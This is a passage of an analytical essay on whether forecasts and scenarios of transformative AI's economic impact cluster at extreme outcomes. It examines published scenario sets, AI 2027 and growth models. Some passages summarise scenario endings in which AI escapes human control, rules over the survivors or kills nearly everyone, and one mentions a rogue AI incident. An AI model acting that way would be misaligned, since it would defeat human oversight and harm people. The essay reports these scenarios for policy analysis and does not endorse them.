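# Scenario forecasts of transformative AI and whether their estimates of impact cluster at the extremes

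## What it means for forecasts of AI's impact to cluster at the extremes

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Researchers disagree about whether and when such systems will exist, and what their effects would be. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that, in the three years after the release of ChatGPT, economists and AI researchers published forecasts in which AI adds anything from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. An economy that grows by 1% a year is about a tenth larger after ten years, while one that grows by 30% a year reaches nearly fourteen times its original size.

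Estimates may range so widely because forecasters assume AI will change either everything or next to nothing, and give little weight to partial outcomes. If many forecasters made this all-or-nothing assumption, their estimates would cluster at both ends of the range, with fewer in between.

Some forecasts fall between the extremes, but how close they are to the middle depends on the scale. The table in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes an extra 1.5% a year from two Goldman Sachs economists and an extra 2.8% from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, both from 2023. On an ordinary scale from 0.1% to 30%, these are near the bottom. On a logarithmic scale, both are close to the midpoint of about 1.7%, which is seventeen times the lowest forecast and a seventeenth of the highest. A forecast near this midpoint can still be unprecedented. Trend growth in output per person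 in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, as The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out, so a sustained extra 2.8% would very probably break the record.

A scenario is a coherent account of one way events could unfold, with or without a probability attached. A forecast is an estimate of how likely an outcome is, or of the range in which some quantity will fall. For example, "AI agents take over most office work by 2032 and wages collapse" is a scenario, whereas "there is a 20% chance that US growth exceeds 5% in 2032" is a forecast. A conditional forecast is an estimate that assumes some other event has happened, and people easily mistake it for a claim that the assumed event will happen.

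### What counts as transformative

The usual definition goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Roughly, transformative AI precipitates a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed version, under which any one of these is enough:

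- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
- AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or over half of world wages as of 2016;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-centred technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The rough definition describes something that happens to the world, while the condition about jobs describes only what AI systems could do. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, but thought that AI meeting the detailed one would "quite likely" meet the rough one too. He may be right, but this step can introduce an all-or-nothing assumption unnoticed, because it treats the ability to do half the world's paid work as nearly equivalent to a second industrial revolution.

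Economists often define transformative AI by a numerical threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, calls AI transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by at least three to five times the historical average. If that average were 1% a year, the threshold would be around 3% to 5%. Explosive growth, which forecasters often define as 30% a year, is a far higher threshold. Growth of 6% could therefore meet one paper's definition and fall well short of another's, and asking whether AI will be transformative reduces a continuous quantity to yes or no. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* shows that "transformative" is also used for small reorganisations of industries that have already occurred.

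*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) tries to fill in the middle of the range by distinguishing how broad a change is from how extreme it is. Nuclear weapons changed warfare irreversibly but left most of daily life intact, so AI with a comparable effect would be "narrowly transformative". Electricity affected nearly everything, and its AI counterpart would be simply "transformative". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reserve "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, large enough to change long-run measures of human welfare. They thought discussion of AI had neglected effects like those of electricity.

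### From capability to impact

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a synthesis of published work for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors checked it. The report separates three stages that forecasters often run together. A capability comes into existence when some system can first perform a task, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when widely used products and workflows incorporate that capability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale.

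In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but opening an account is a much smaller change than reorganising a factory. Sarma and colleagues conclude that because such lags can be long, an AI researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. Their forecasts would still appear to conflict on a chart of "when AI changes everything".

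Forecasts can make an all-or-nothing assumption at every link. For capability, the assumption is that AI can do nothing that matters before a single arrival date and everything after it. Measured ability has been much more uneven. Sarma and colleagues describe one attempt to score models across ten domains of human cognition, in which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe gaps in long-term memory. A forecaster who asks only whether AGI has arrived would answer "no" for both models and miss the improvement between them.

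Extreme forecasts tend to assume either that a capable system will be deployed everywhere at once or that regulation and liability will keep it out. A field experiment at Boston Consulting Group suggests why firms might settle on partial use. Consultants with GPT-4 completed more tasks and did them better than those without it when the tasks were within the model's capabilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. A firm that learned this would adopt the tool for some of its work.

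*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises an argument by the economist Ben Jones that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited. This is a reason to doubt that highly intelligent AI would lead directly to explosive growth. But such bottlenecks don't imply a small impact, since even a gain limited to two extra percentage points of growth a year would be very large.

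How strongly estimates of AI's impact cluster at the extremes depends on whether the factors behind it rise and fall together. Suppose AI's effect, as a share of its maximum, is the product of three fractions: the share of work that AI can do, the share of that work for which people use it, and the share of the potential gain that reaches the economy. Each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. If the fractions are independent, AI has a one in eight chance of achieving 73% of its maximum effect and a one in eight chance of achieving 0.1%. The remaining three quarters of the probability is split evenly between 8.1% and 0.9%. If a common cause makes all three fractions high or all three low, the only possible outcomes are 73% and 0.1%, and they are equally likely.

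A forecaster who expects AI's impact to be either very large or very small may be assuming that the steps leading to impact share a common cause. Sufficiently capable AI might be that cause if it speeds up its own deployment, by adapting to each organisation and solving the problems that usually delay adoption. Others expect rapid progress inside laboratories and slow change outside them. An all-or-nothing pattern in a forecast does not settle which view is right.

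### Four patterns that look alike

A chart of AI forecasts with a hump at each end can arise in four ways.

One person's distribution may be bimodal, meaning that it has two separate peaks. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, quotes an Open Philanthropy report on growth to 2100 that concludes, "Both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible." That sentence is consistent with two peaks, but also with a distribution that is flat from stagnation to 30% growth. To tell which is right, we would need to know how much probability lies in the middle.

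The humps may instead come from combining different people's forecasts, each with a single peak. For example, "scaling maximalists" expect AGI by the early 2030s and a fast transformation after it, while "economic skeptics" may accept early AGI but still expect the economy to change only in the 2040s or later. Sarma and colleagues, who describe these types of expert, warn that they are idealised points on a spectrum and that many experts hold mixed views. Sorting people into camps can therefore make their forecasts look more clustered than they are.

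Forecasts also cluster at the extremes when researchers choose extreme scenarios to study, even if everyone's beliefs are moderate. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky recommends asking of any cause, "What are the most extreme scenarios, importance-wise, even if they're unlikely?" The organisers of a 2025 economics conference told contributors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that transformative AI exists. Agrawal and colleagues were open about this assumption and about the uncertainty over whether such AI is feasible. The sixteen analyses in their volume are conditional forecasts, so they don't show that the contributors expect an imminent transformation. There are good reasons to choose scenarios this way, just as defence planners have good reasons to prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing that one is likely.

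Finally, results may cluster at the extremes because some growth models give modest results on one side of a threshold and explosive ones on the other, so a small change in an input can have a very large effect. Such results show how the equations behave, but they aren't a forecast until someone assigns probabilities to the inputs.

### Ten forecasters

Opposed opinions and shared uncertainty are the hardest of these to tell apart, because the usual way of combining forecasts hides the difference. Suppose five forecasters are sure that growth will be 1% and five are sure that it will be 30%. In a second group, all ten give each outcome an even chance. Averaging the probabilities within either group gives the same pooled distribution, with a 50% chance of 1% growth and a 50% chance of 30% growth.

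| | Five sure of 1%, five sure of 30% | All ten at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled chance of 30% growth | 50% | 50% |
| Pooled mean | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Average variance within a forecaster's own distribution | 0 | 210.25 |
| Variance between forecasters' means | 210.25 | 0 |
| Pooled chance of 30% growth after new evidence | 50% | 75% |

Both groups have the same total variance, but in the first group it comes entirely from disagreement between people, and in the second entirely from each person's own uncertainty.

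The last row shows a practical consequence. Let some evidence arrive that is three times as likely if growth is heading for 30% as if it is heading for 1%. Everyone in the second group moves from even odds to three to one. Nobody in the first group moves, because no evidence can shift a person who is already certain. (Whoever runs the pool could give more weight to the members whose view fits the evidence, and would then also arrive at 75%, but that is a decision about the pool. The members are as stubborn as before.)

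Asking each person for a single number would mislead in a different way. Members of the first group would answer either 1 or 30. If the ten members of the second group each reported the average of their own forecast, they would all answer 15.5. They would look like moderates who agree, even though each of them thinks that outcome is impossible.

Economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. That figure could mean that every economist put the chance at 14%, or that a seventh of them were convinced and the rest dismissed the idea. Telling these apart requires each economist's own probabilities.

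### Extreme estimates and biased ones

An estimate is extreme relative to something else, such as the historical record or other people's estimates. It is biased if the method behind it errs systematically in one direction. Neither property implies the other. If AI's impact is likely to be either very large or very small, an accurate forecast should concentrate probability at those two extremes rather than spread it evenly over the middle.

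Epidemics show how outcomes can cluster at the extremes. An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, but in the simplest textbook model it reaches more than half the population if each case infects 1.5. Someone unsure which side of the threshold a new disease falls on should therefore put little probability on it infecting about 5% of the population in the end.

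The claim that AI resembles an epidemic rests on feedback. Better AI might speed up AI research, which would produce better AI. Karnofsky argues more broadly that economic growth has mostly accelerated over the very long run, and suggests that the steady growth of the last 200 years could be a "blip" before technology restores the feedback loop. He also says there are good reasons not to put much weight on this projection. The opposing view is that hardware, data or scarce theoretical insight would limit the feedback. Even with feedback, change need not be sudden. Sarma and colleagues report that, under many choices of inputs to the best-known model of AI-driven research, AI transforms the world substantially before it fully matches human ability. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, though interested in intermediate levels of impact, allow that radical change might arrive with no milder stage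 before it.

Karnofsky treats the common objection that a forecast is too wild as a claim about its starting probability, and the burden of proof as the evidence needed to move from there. An Open Philanthropy report estimated about a 13% chance of AGI by 2060 using almost no details about AI, only how long people had been trying to build it and how much effort they had put in. Karnofsky's own estimate for transformative AI by that year is about 50%. He describes the report's probabilities as "not much lower" than his, which seems to understate the gap. Moving from 13% to 50% requires evidence about seven times as likely if AGI is coming by 2060 as if it isn't. Detailed knowledge of the field could perhaps supply that. The argument with a critic is then about the quality of that evidence, because the 13% already accounts for how wild the conclusion seems.

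The shape of the distribution alone therefore can't show that forecasters are biased. The most direct test is to compare their forecasts with outcomes. About 30% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 30% probability should happen. But this test requires many resolved forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks. A single result is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave it a substantial probability, but strong evidence against one who gave it no chance. For example, growth of 5% would refute all twenty of the imaginary forecasters above, whichever group they belonged to.

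Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent can reveal errors before the outcome is known. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, gives wide deployment a 40% chance if AGI arrives, and believes that explosive growth requires both. Giving explosive growth a 35% chance would contradict those estimates, which allow at most 20%.

A critic can also argue that forecasters are making an error of judgement that psychologists have documented, such as rating a detailed story as more likely than a single claim it contains. The critic has to show both that these forecasters make the error and that it pushes their estimates towards the extremes, since a vivid story about a moderate future might well inflate estimates of moderate impact instead.

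## How scenarios of AI deployment are built and which outcomes they cover

Published scenarios describe in detail the futures their authors want other people to consider, so they can be checked for missing middle outcomes, such as partial deployment. Which outcomes a set of scenarios includes depends heavily on how its authors built it. They may have left out partial deployment because they thought it unlikely, because their method couldn't generate it, or because they wanted to keep the set short.

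### Listing parameters and striking out combinations

Morphological analysis is a systematic way to generate possible futures. The analyst lists the uncertain factors that matter (the parameters), gives each a few possible values and writes out every combination. The analyst then removes combinations that contradict themselves and turns a handful of the rest into stories.

The number of combinations grows very fast as parameters and values are added. Ten parameters with five values each give 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, combinations, while ten with two values each give 1,024. Analysts therefore have a strong reason to prefer yes-or-no parameters, although these can't represent intermediate cases.

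*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios with two endings each. CFG developed the scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025 from nine yes-or-no parameters, which have 512 possible combinations. Four parameters are technical: whether economically useful agents exist, whether AI can automate much of AI research, whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse, and whether developers have a method for keeping very capable systems aligned with their goals. The other five concern competition and politics, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead and whether the major powers have signed a binding safety agreement.

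Each parameter has a threshold. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents could make the whole process at least three times as fast, so a world where they make it 2.9 times as fast gets the same value as one where they don't help at all.

None of the nine parameters measures how widely people use AI. CFG started with 25 candidates and kept those that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It removed "quick AI uptake" (more than a billion people using AI every week) and "job loss" (a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment), classing both as downstream. CFG reasoned that uptake depends heavily on what AI systems can do, who develops them, whether they are safe enough to ship, and how intense the competition is.

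That is a sensible reason to leave uptake out of a list of independent causes, but it means the grid does not distinguish a world where firms buy capable agents from one where they mostly don't. Even the parameter called "economically useful agents" is a test of ability, so agents that passed but went unsold would still count as a yes. To pass, agents must reliably perform tasks of more than five steps from low-paid and average-paid jobs, and roughly match people on the relevant benchmarks.

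The growth in combinations does little to justify leaving out deployment. A tenth parameter for deployment, with the values "little", "partial" and "nearly complete", would have raised the total from 512 to 1,536. But many of the new combinations, such as nearly complete deployment of agents that don't work, would have been inconsistent and easy to strike out. The team would then have had to consider capable AI that spreads slowly, which would have been among the remaining combinations.

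### How 512 combinations became ten endings

CFG discarded combinations that its team judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, working through pairs and triplets of parameters instead of reading all 512. It gives four examples:

- unsolved alignment without automated AI research, because less capable systems make alignment less critical;
- a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement;
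- powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) without large-scale misuse;
- an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research.

If each rule deletes exactly the combinations it describes, 210 of the 512 remain. (The code printed beside the rule on open-weight models seems to specify the opposite pairing, but the count is the same either way.) Automated AI research is present in half of the original 512 combinations but in 168 of the remaining 210, or 80%, because two of the four rules apply only to combinations without it.

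The 80% is a share of combinations, not CFG's estimate of how likely automated research is. But it shows how consistency checks can remove more scenarios from one side of a set than from the other. If AI progresses slowly, an arms race and an alignment crisis matter less, so there are fewer distinct scenarios to describe. Slow scenarios could still differ greatly in how many firms adopt AI, which occupations shrink and who gains, but CFG had already removed the parameters for those differences.

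Unlike the other rules, the rule on open-weight models is not about consistency. CFG says it dropped the future in which open models are benign "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy and because it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. The absence of that future is therefore not a sign of pessimism about open models.

The team used judgement to reduce a couple of hundred combinations to about ten scenarios. It grouped the combinations into clusters and kept a variation within a cluster as a separate scenario only if changing that parameter would alter the decisions a policymaker faced. Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts. CFG excluded people directly affiliated with industry to keep the group independent of commercial interests.

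The experts' comments led CFG to add at least one less extreme outcome. The first version of the arms race scenario assumed that state-backed competition would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that governments might act with more restraint and settle into a long, polarised standoff, so CFG wrote both endings. This is only one case, but it suggests that outside criticism can identify intermediate outcomes that a small team has missed.

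### Where deployment enters the stories

CFG's grid does not cover deployment, so the writers had to add it while drafting each story year by year. They described it in some detail and in quite different ways.

In *Plateau*, AI progress stalls because developers run short of high-quality data and fail to build reliable general agents. CFG assumes that integrating AI into complex business processes takes "years, not months", because firms have to customise the systems, review their security and train staff. AI use still spreads in this scenario. Accountants rely on specialised agents to reconcile financial statements, and by 2029 most people see AI as just another tool.

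The agents in *Big AI* are more capable. Like interns, they can complete projects lasting several hours but still need frequent guidance. Some multinationals require staff to use agents for everything, while inertia and poor internal incentives slow others. In the ending *The agent economy*, many developed countries report modest but measurable increases in growth by late 2028.

Adoption is far quicker in *Take-off*, where AI systems automate their own development. In November 2028, a company releases a system that could already replace nearly every remote knowledge worker, if permitted. CFG writes that "real-world friction" has replaced capability as the bottleneck. But by 2030, AI systems run entire organisations, and their nominal leaders approve what the systems recommend.

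The pace of integration therefore rises with capability. Modest AI takes years to fit into a firm, whereas very capable AI integrates itself through the software employees already use. This is the common cause discussed earlier, that capable AI speeds up its own deployment. CFG may be right about this, but the writers built the relationship into the stories, so the stories can't be evidence for it.

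Governments can limit deployment even as AI becomes more capable. In *Diplomacy*, a rogue AI incident leads to a bilateral agreement under which American and Chinese companies may develop more capable models but not release them publicly. In one ending, *Licensed utopia*, a treaty replaces this agreement and permits models up to a capability threshold, which member countries review each year. In *Multipolar world*, one of the arms race endings, governments restrict commercial AI because they can't distinguish it from banned military work.

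No ending describes very capable AI that companies are free to sell but ordinary firms adopt slowly. This outcome is roughly what Sarma and colleagues call the economic skeptic's position. Its omission may matter. They also note that some people find rapid progress with slow diffusion particularly concerning, because outsiders would see little of what was happening inside the laboratories.

The numbers that accompany CFG's stories have a similar gap, because they don't cover adoption, employment or output, although CFG said it was working on broader economic and social measures. CFG drew curves for one input to AI, the computing power used in the largest training run, and one measure of capability, AI's score on a set of machine learning research tasks. Initial growth in computing power ranges from a factor of 2.5 a year in *Plateau* to 3.5 in *Take-off*, and growth slows over time in every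 scenario. The curves follow from the stories, so they make the scenarios easier to compare but don't test them.

### One detailed story with models behind it

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, instead follows one path in great detail, from the systems of 2025 to AI that automates AI research and then far exceeds human ability. The path splits into two endings only near the end of the scenario. In one, the developers race ahead and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the developers slow down, regain control and produce superintelligent AI that follows human instructions.

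Sarma and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as the most detailed public account of the view that more computing power and AI-assisted research will soon be enough for AGI. Separate quantitative forecasts support parts of the scenario. One estimates when AI will reach particular levels of ability. Another uses chip production, hardware improvements and supply constraints to estimate the computing power available to leading developers. According to CFG, which borrowed from this work, the forecast is that the leading company's computing power will grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

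These models make the scenario's capability forecasts much easier to criticise, because someone who thinks chip production will grow more slowly can change that number and see how the dates change. There is no comparable model of deployment. The scenario describes AI products, job losses and robot factories, but it doesn't include a separate estimate of how long a hospital or a building firm would take to reorganise around AI. Its economy changes fast mainly because the AI has become so capable.

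The supporting forecasts put probabilities on dates, but that doesn't give the whole story a probability. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. The story could still be more likely than any other told in the same detail. *AI 2027* may therefore have been a reasonable best guess at the path even if its authors thought that events would probably depart from it somewhere. (Kokotajlo has since moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.)

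A single story is good for showing how one development might lead to another, but poor for showing a range of outcomes. Readers can see the path its authors favour, but not how much weight they give to a world in which the same capabilities arrive and half the economy does not use them for a decade.

### Starting from slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also published in April 2025, starts with the diffusion of AI through the economy, the subject *AI 2027* covers least. It treats diffusion as the slow step and predicts that it will take decades, as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies.

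Sarma and colleagues cite the essay for the view that the economy may change slowly even while AI keeps improving quickly. Automating physical work requires robots and factories. Companies have to reorganise before they see much benefit, and regulators, unions and the public may slow the change.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* belongs near the middle of the range of impact. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale puts electricity only one level below an industrial revolution. The word "normal" can make the essay sound like a forecast of almost no effect, and people often contrast it with *AI 2027* as if the two marked the ends of the range.

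The essay has the reverse weakness to *AI 2027*. It examines deployment carefully, but historical evidence about electricity can't settle whether a system that helps install itself would spread at the same pace. The essay also argues for one outlook rather than setting out a range of futures with probabilities.

### What the endings cover

The table compares how the scenarios in these three works end. "Broad" means AI runs or pervades most of the economy. "Partial" means many people use AI, but much work remains outside its reach or its users' control. "Held back" means governments keep more capable systems off the civilian market.

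| Ending | Story stops | Civilian deployment | Effect described |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG: A bright winter | 2029 | Partial | AI becomes an everyday tool after an investment crash |
| CFG: Decentralised mayhem | Mid-2029 | Partial | Automated cybercrime and costly defences |
| CFG: The agent economy | Late 2028 | Partial | Modest rise in growth in many rich countries |
| CFG: Silicon blackmail | Late 2028 | Partial | US growth up one percentage point; five firms dominate |
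| CFG: Licensed utopia | Late 2032 | Broad | Global growth of 7% a year |
| CFG: Unstable pause | Mid-2031 | Held back | Research agents run only in secure government projects |
| CFG: Hot war | Mid-2028 | Unclear | War over Taiwan |
| CFG: Multipolar world | Late 2029 | Held back | Standoff between three blocs |
| CFG: The cognitive revolution | Late 2032 | Broad | Global growth above 10% a year |
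| CFG: Loss of control | 2032, epilogue to 2196 | Broad | AI rules; 220 million people remain |
| *AI 2027*: race | About 2030 | Broad | Human extinction |
| *AI 2027*: slowdown | About 2030 | Broad | Abundance under controlled superintelligence |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Decades ahead | Partial for decades | Gradual change comparable to electricity |

Four of CFG's ten endings have partial deployment, or six counting the two in which governments hold AI back. Neither ending of *AI 2027* does. The growth figures in CFG's endings, which are one extra percentage point, 7% and just over 10%, also fall between the extremes. All are well above negligible and well below the 30% often used to define explosive growth.

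CFG's scenarios cover low-impact outcomes less fully than moderate ones. Even in *A bright winter*, coding assistants, research tools and digital companions each attract tens of millions of users. None of the scenarios ends with AI confined to a niche or the economy largely unchanged. Sarma and colleagues leave a similar gap. They accept that a technical plateau, tighter credit, regulation or public backlash could plausibly cause another AI winter, but choose not to develop that scenario in detail.

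The endings are hard to compare because the scenarios stop at different times. All four of CFG's scenarios that end in partial deployment stop by the middle of 2029, while the three that end in broad deployment run to 2032. Perhaps *The agent economy* would look much more like *Licensed utopia* if it continued for four more years. If *Take-off* had stopped at the end of 2028, it too would have shown partial deployment, with a powerful new system only weeks old. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from the different end dates. To distinguish slow deployment from deployment that stays limited, an author would have to describe every scenario in the same year, and preferably in several.

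Labels can also hide the size of an effect. Sarma and colleagues report two definitions of a "slow takeoff". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase for a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence that takes decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, meant that the economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, which no large economy has sustained. A planner who used Christiano's slow takeoff as the moderate case would leave out nearly all the outcomes that most economists expect.

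Another way to sort views of advanced AI is by the effect considered decisive. The dominance doctrine is that whoever builds the most advanced AI first gains overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine is that people lose control of AI and die out or lose their future. The replacement doctrine is that AI takes over most human work without either outcome. *AI 2027*'s race ending is a clear case of extinction. *The cognitive revolution* is mostly replacement. *Silicon blackmail* describes a commercial form of dominance, in which the three American AI firms still operating in Europe can threaten its economy by hinting that they will leave.

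The doctrines help separate fears that people often merge, but they don't help identify moderate outcomes. For example, AI that takes over a tenth of office work and AI that takes over all of it are both on the path to replacement. *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't fit any of the three doctrines well. Anyone who chose one scenario to represent each doctrine would get three very large effects, whatever they expected to happen.

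### Preparing for a future without predicting it

A planner can have good reasons to choose an extreme scenario without thinking it likely, as with a war over Taiwan. Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for scenarios that are plausible, have serious consequences and require preparation, especially where preparation is lacking.

They add that plans made for a difficult scenario often work in easier ones. Planning for the easiest scenario gives no similar protection. A government that prepares for very capable AI in 2030 might recruit technical staff and learn to test dangerous systems. If such AI arrives in 2050 instead, the staff and the tests will still have been useful.

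Scenarios can also reveal disagreements that a probability would hide. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Two officials who both saw a 40% chance of AGI by some date would seem to agree, even if one meant a good office assistant and the other a machine able to run a research laboratory.

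These are strong reasons to include extreme scenarios but weaker reasons to include only those, because an intermediate outcome isn't always an easier version of an extreme one. For example, if AI gradually displaces some office workers, retraining and help with moving to a new job may be enough. Sarma and colleagues point out that these measures could fail if AI rapidly automated a broad range of cognitive work, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. In *Licensed utopia*, governments give up on retraining and turn to large-scale redistribution. A country that prepared only for that world could have an excellent plan for a universal income but lack a good way to help a town where two employers have cut a fifth of their clerical staff.

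The slow spread of very capable AI would also pass the planners' own test. It is plausible enough that serious economists expect it. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that in past technological revolutions the balance of power shifted more towards the countries that spread a technology widely through their economies than towards those that invented it first. If he is right, a government that assumes deployment will happen without its help could neglect what most affects the balance of power.

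Preparing for extreme outcomes also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues mention research that never happens and rules that favour large companies over start-ups. They also warn that an appeal to catastrophe, taken far enough, can justify almost any level of spending. They propose starting with measures that would be worthwhile on any timeline and stating openly which other measures depend on a particular one. This approach works better if the set of timelines includes some undramatic ones.

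### What the authors believe

CFG considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously. The four partial endings out of ten therefore don't imply a 40% chance of partial deployment. Two people could agree with everything in CFG's scenarios and still disagree about which is most likely, with one giving *Plateau* a 90% chance and the other giving *Take-off* 90%.

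CFG leaves out the numbers but still makes some judgements of likelihood. One of its main conclusions is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", on the grounds that even wide adoption of existing systems could change work and culture. This forecast is vague, but it is better evidence of what the authors believe than the scenarios' endings are. It suggests they put little weight on the bottom of the range, but it doesn't show how they would divide the rest between one extra point of growth and ten.

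Readers can sometimes infer from a set of scenarios what the team behind it thinks causes what. For example, CFG treats uptake as downstream of the other parameters, which shows that the team thought it could infer differences in uptake from them. The choice of curves is also evidence of a team's causal views, though a team may simply draw the curves for which it has data.

Some published scenarios share contributors and estimates, so agreement between them is not independent evidence. CFG's expert group included Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both co-wrote *AI 2027*, and CFG used that project's estimates of computing power as an upper bound for its own. CFG's staff also met regularly with other scenario writers to criticise one another's drafts. This probably improved the work, but it also means that an assumption shared by several sets of scenarios, such as fast deployment of very capable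 AI, may have come from a single source.

To find out whether scenario writers neglect moderate outcomes, someone would have to ask them for probabilities and include "none of these" as an option. Ten endings can't cover everything that might happen, and a sensible author might put most of the probability on futures that nobody has written up. That author's forecast would then depend mainly on whether those futures look more like *Plateau* or *Take-off*.

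## Why economic models give either small or explosive effects

A scenario writer can leave the size of an effect vague, but an economist who builds a model has to put a number on every input, so readers can trace a small or explosive result back to its assumptions. AI Frontiers collected forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth, and attributes the spread to three disagreements. First, forecasters disagree about which tasks AI can do. Sceptics expect it to stay with tasks that have a clear measure of success, such as transcribing audio, while others expect it to progress to diagnosing patients. Second, they disagree about whether regulation, liability and the difficulty of reorganising firms will keep capable systems out of use. Third, they disagree about whether AI can do research, which would speed up discovery in general.

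The gap is wider than the article suggests. It compares a productivity gain of 0.71%, from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, with growth of 18% in scenarios by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, and calls the difference 25-fold. But the 0.71% is a total over ten years, while the 18% is annual, so the difference per year is about 250-fold. The article's chart also mixes forecasts for the United States with forecasts for the whole world, and replaces any range with its median, which hides how unsure the original forecasters were.

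### Adding up savings task by task

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) relies on Hulten's theorem. The theorem says that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of total spending multiplied by the percentage fall in their cost. Similarly, a bakery that spends 10% of its budget on bookkeeping and buys software that halves that cost saves about 5% of its budget.

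For AI, as *AI Economics* (2026) sets out, the calculation is a product of four numbers. Acemoglu's values are roughly:

- 20% of work, measured by wages, consists of tasks that AI could do or help with;
- 23% of that work will be worth handing to AI within ten years;
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of those tasks;
- labour makes up 53% of their total cost.

The product is 0.66%, the upper limit that Acemoglu's working-paper version gives for the rise in total factor productivity over ten years. That is just under 0.07 percentage points a year. He then argues that the early evidence comes from easy tasks and that AI will do less well on hard ones, where success depends on context and answers are difficult to check. An April 2024 draft of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* started from a slightly higher figure, 0.71%, and this adjustment lowered it to below 0.55%.

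This method multiplies several fractions together, so it tends to give small numbers, and no choice of inputs can make it produce explosive growth. Suppose AI could help with half of all work, 80% of that were worth handing over, and the saving in labour cost were 50%. The gain would be about 11% over ten years, or one percentage point a year. That is sixteen times Acemoglu's estimate and would be remarkable for a rich country, but not explosive. Even if AI did all the work at no cost, the formula would give only 53% over ten years, or a little over 4% a year.

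The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but omits the most important channels. Its main example is research. The essay argues that if more fields could make advances by spending on computing power, productivity growth might double even without anything as dramatic as a machine scientist. This seems a fair criticism of the paper's scope, but less clearly of its estimate, because discoveries made late in a ten-year period would have little time to affect output.

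The inputs also describe AI at a single point in time. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models, such as GPT-4, and not those of later ones. A ten-year forecast of AI's impact that holds capability near its starting level is more like a conditional forecast of what happens if AI stops improving and firms slowly adopt what already exists.

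### When output can buy more workers

Economists usually expect growth to settle down because investment can't produce people. A country can build more machines, but each new machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less output than the one before. AI that could do any job would remove this limit. Firms could spend revenue on chips that do the work of extra staff. That work would bring in more revenue, and some of it could be research that made everything else more productive.

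Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, state when this loop speeds up instead of fading. In their model, output is A × K<sup>β</sup>. K stands for everything that investment can add to, A is the level of technology, and β measures how fast output rises with K. Spending on research raises A, though ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/φ measures how much research still pays: doubling research spending eventually multiplies A by 2<sup>λ/φ</sup>. Growth accelerates if

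λ/φ + β > 1.

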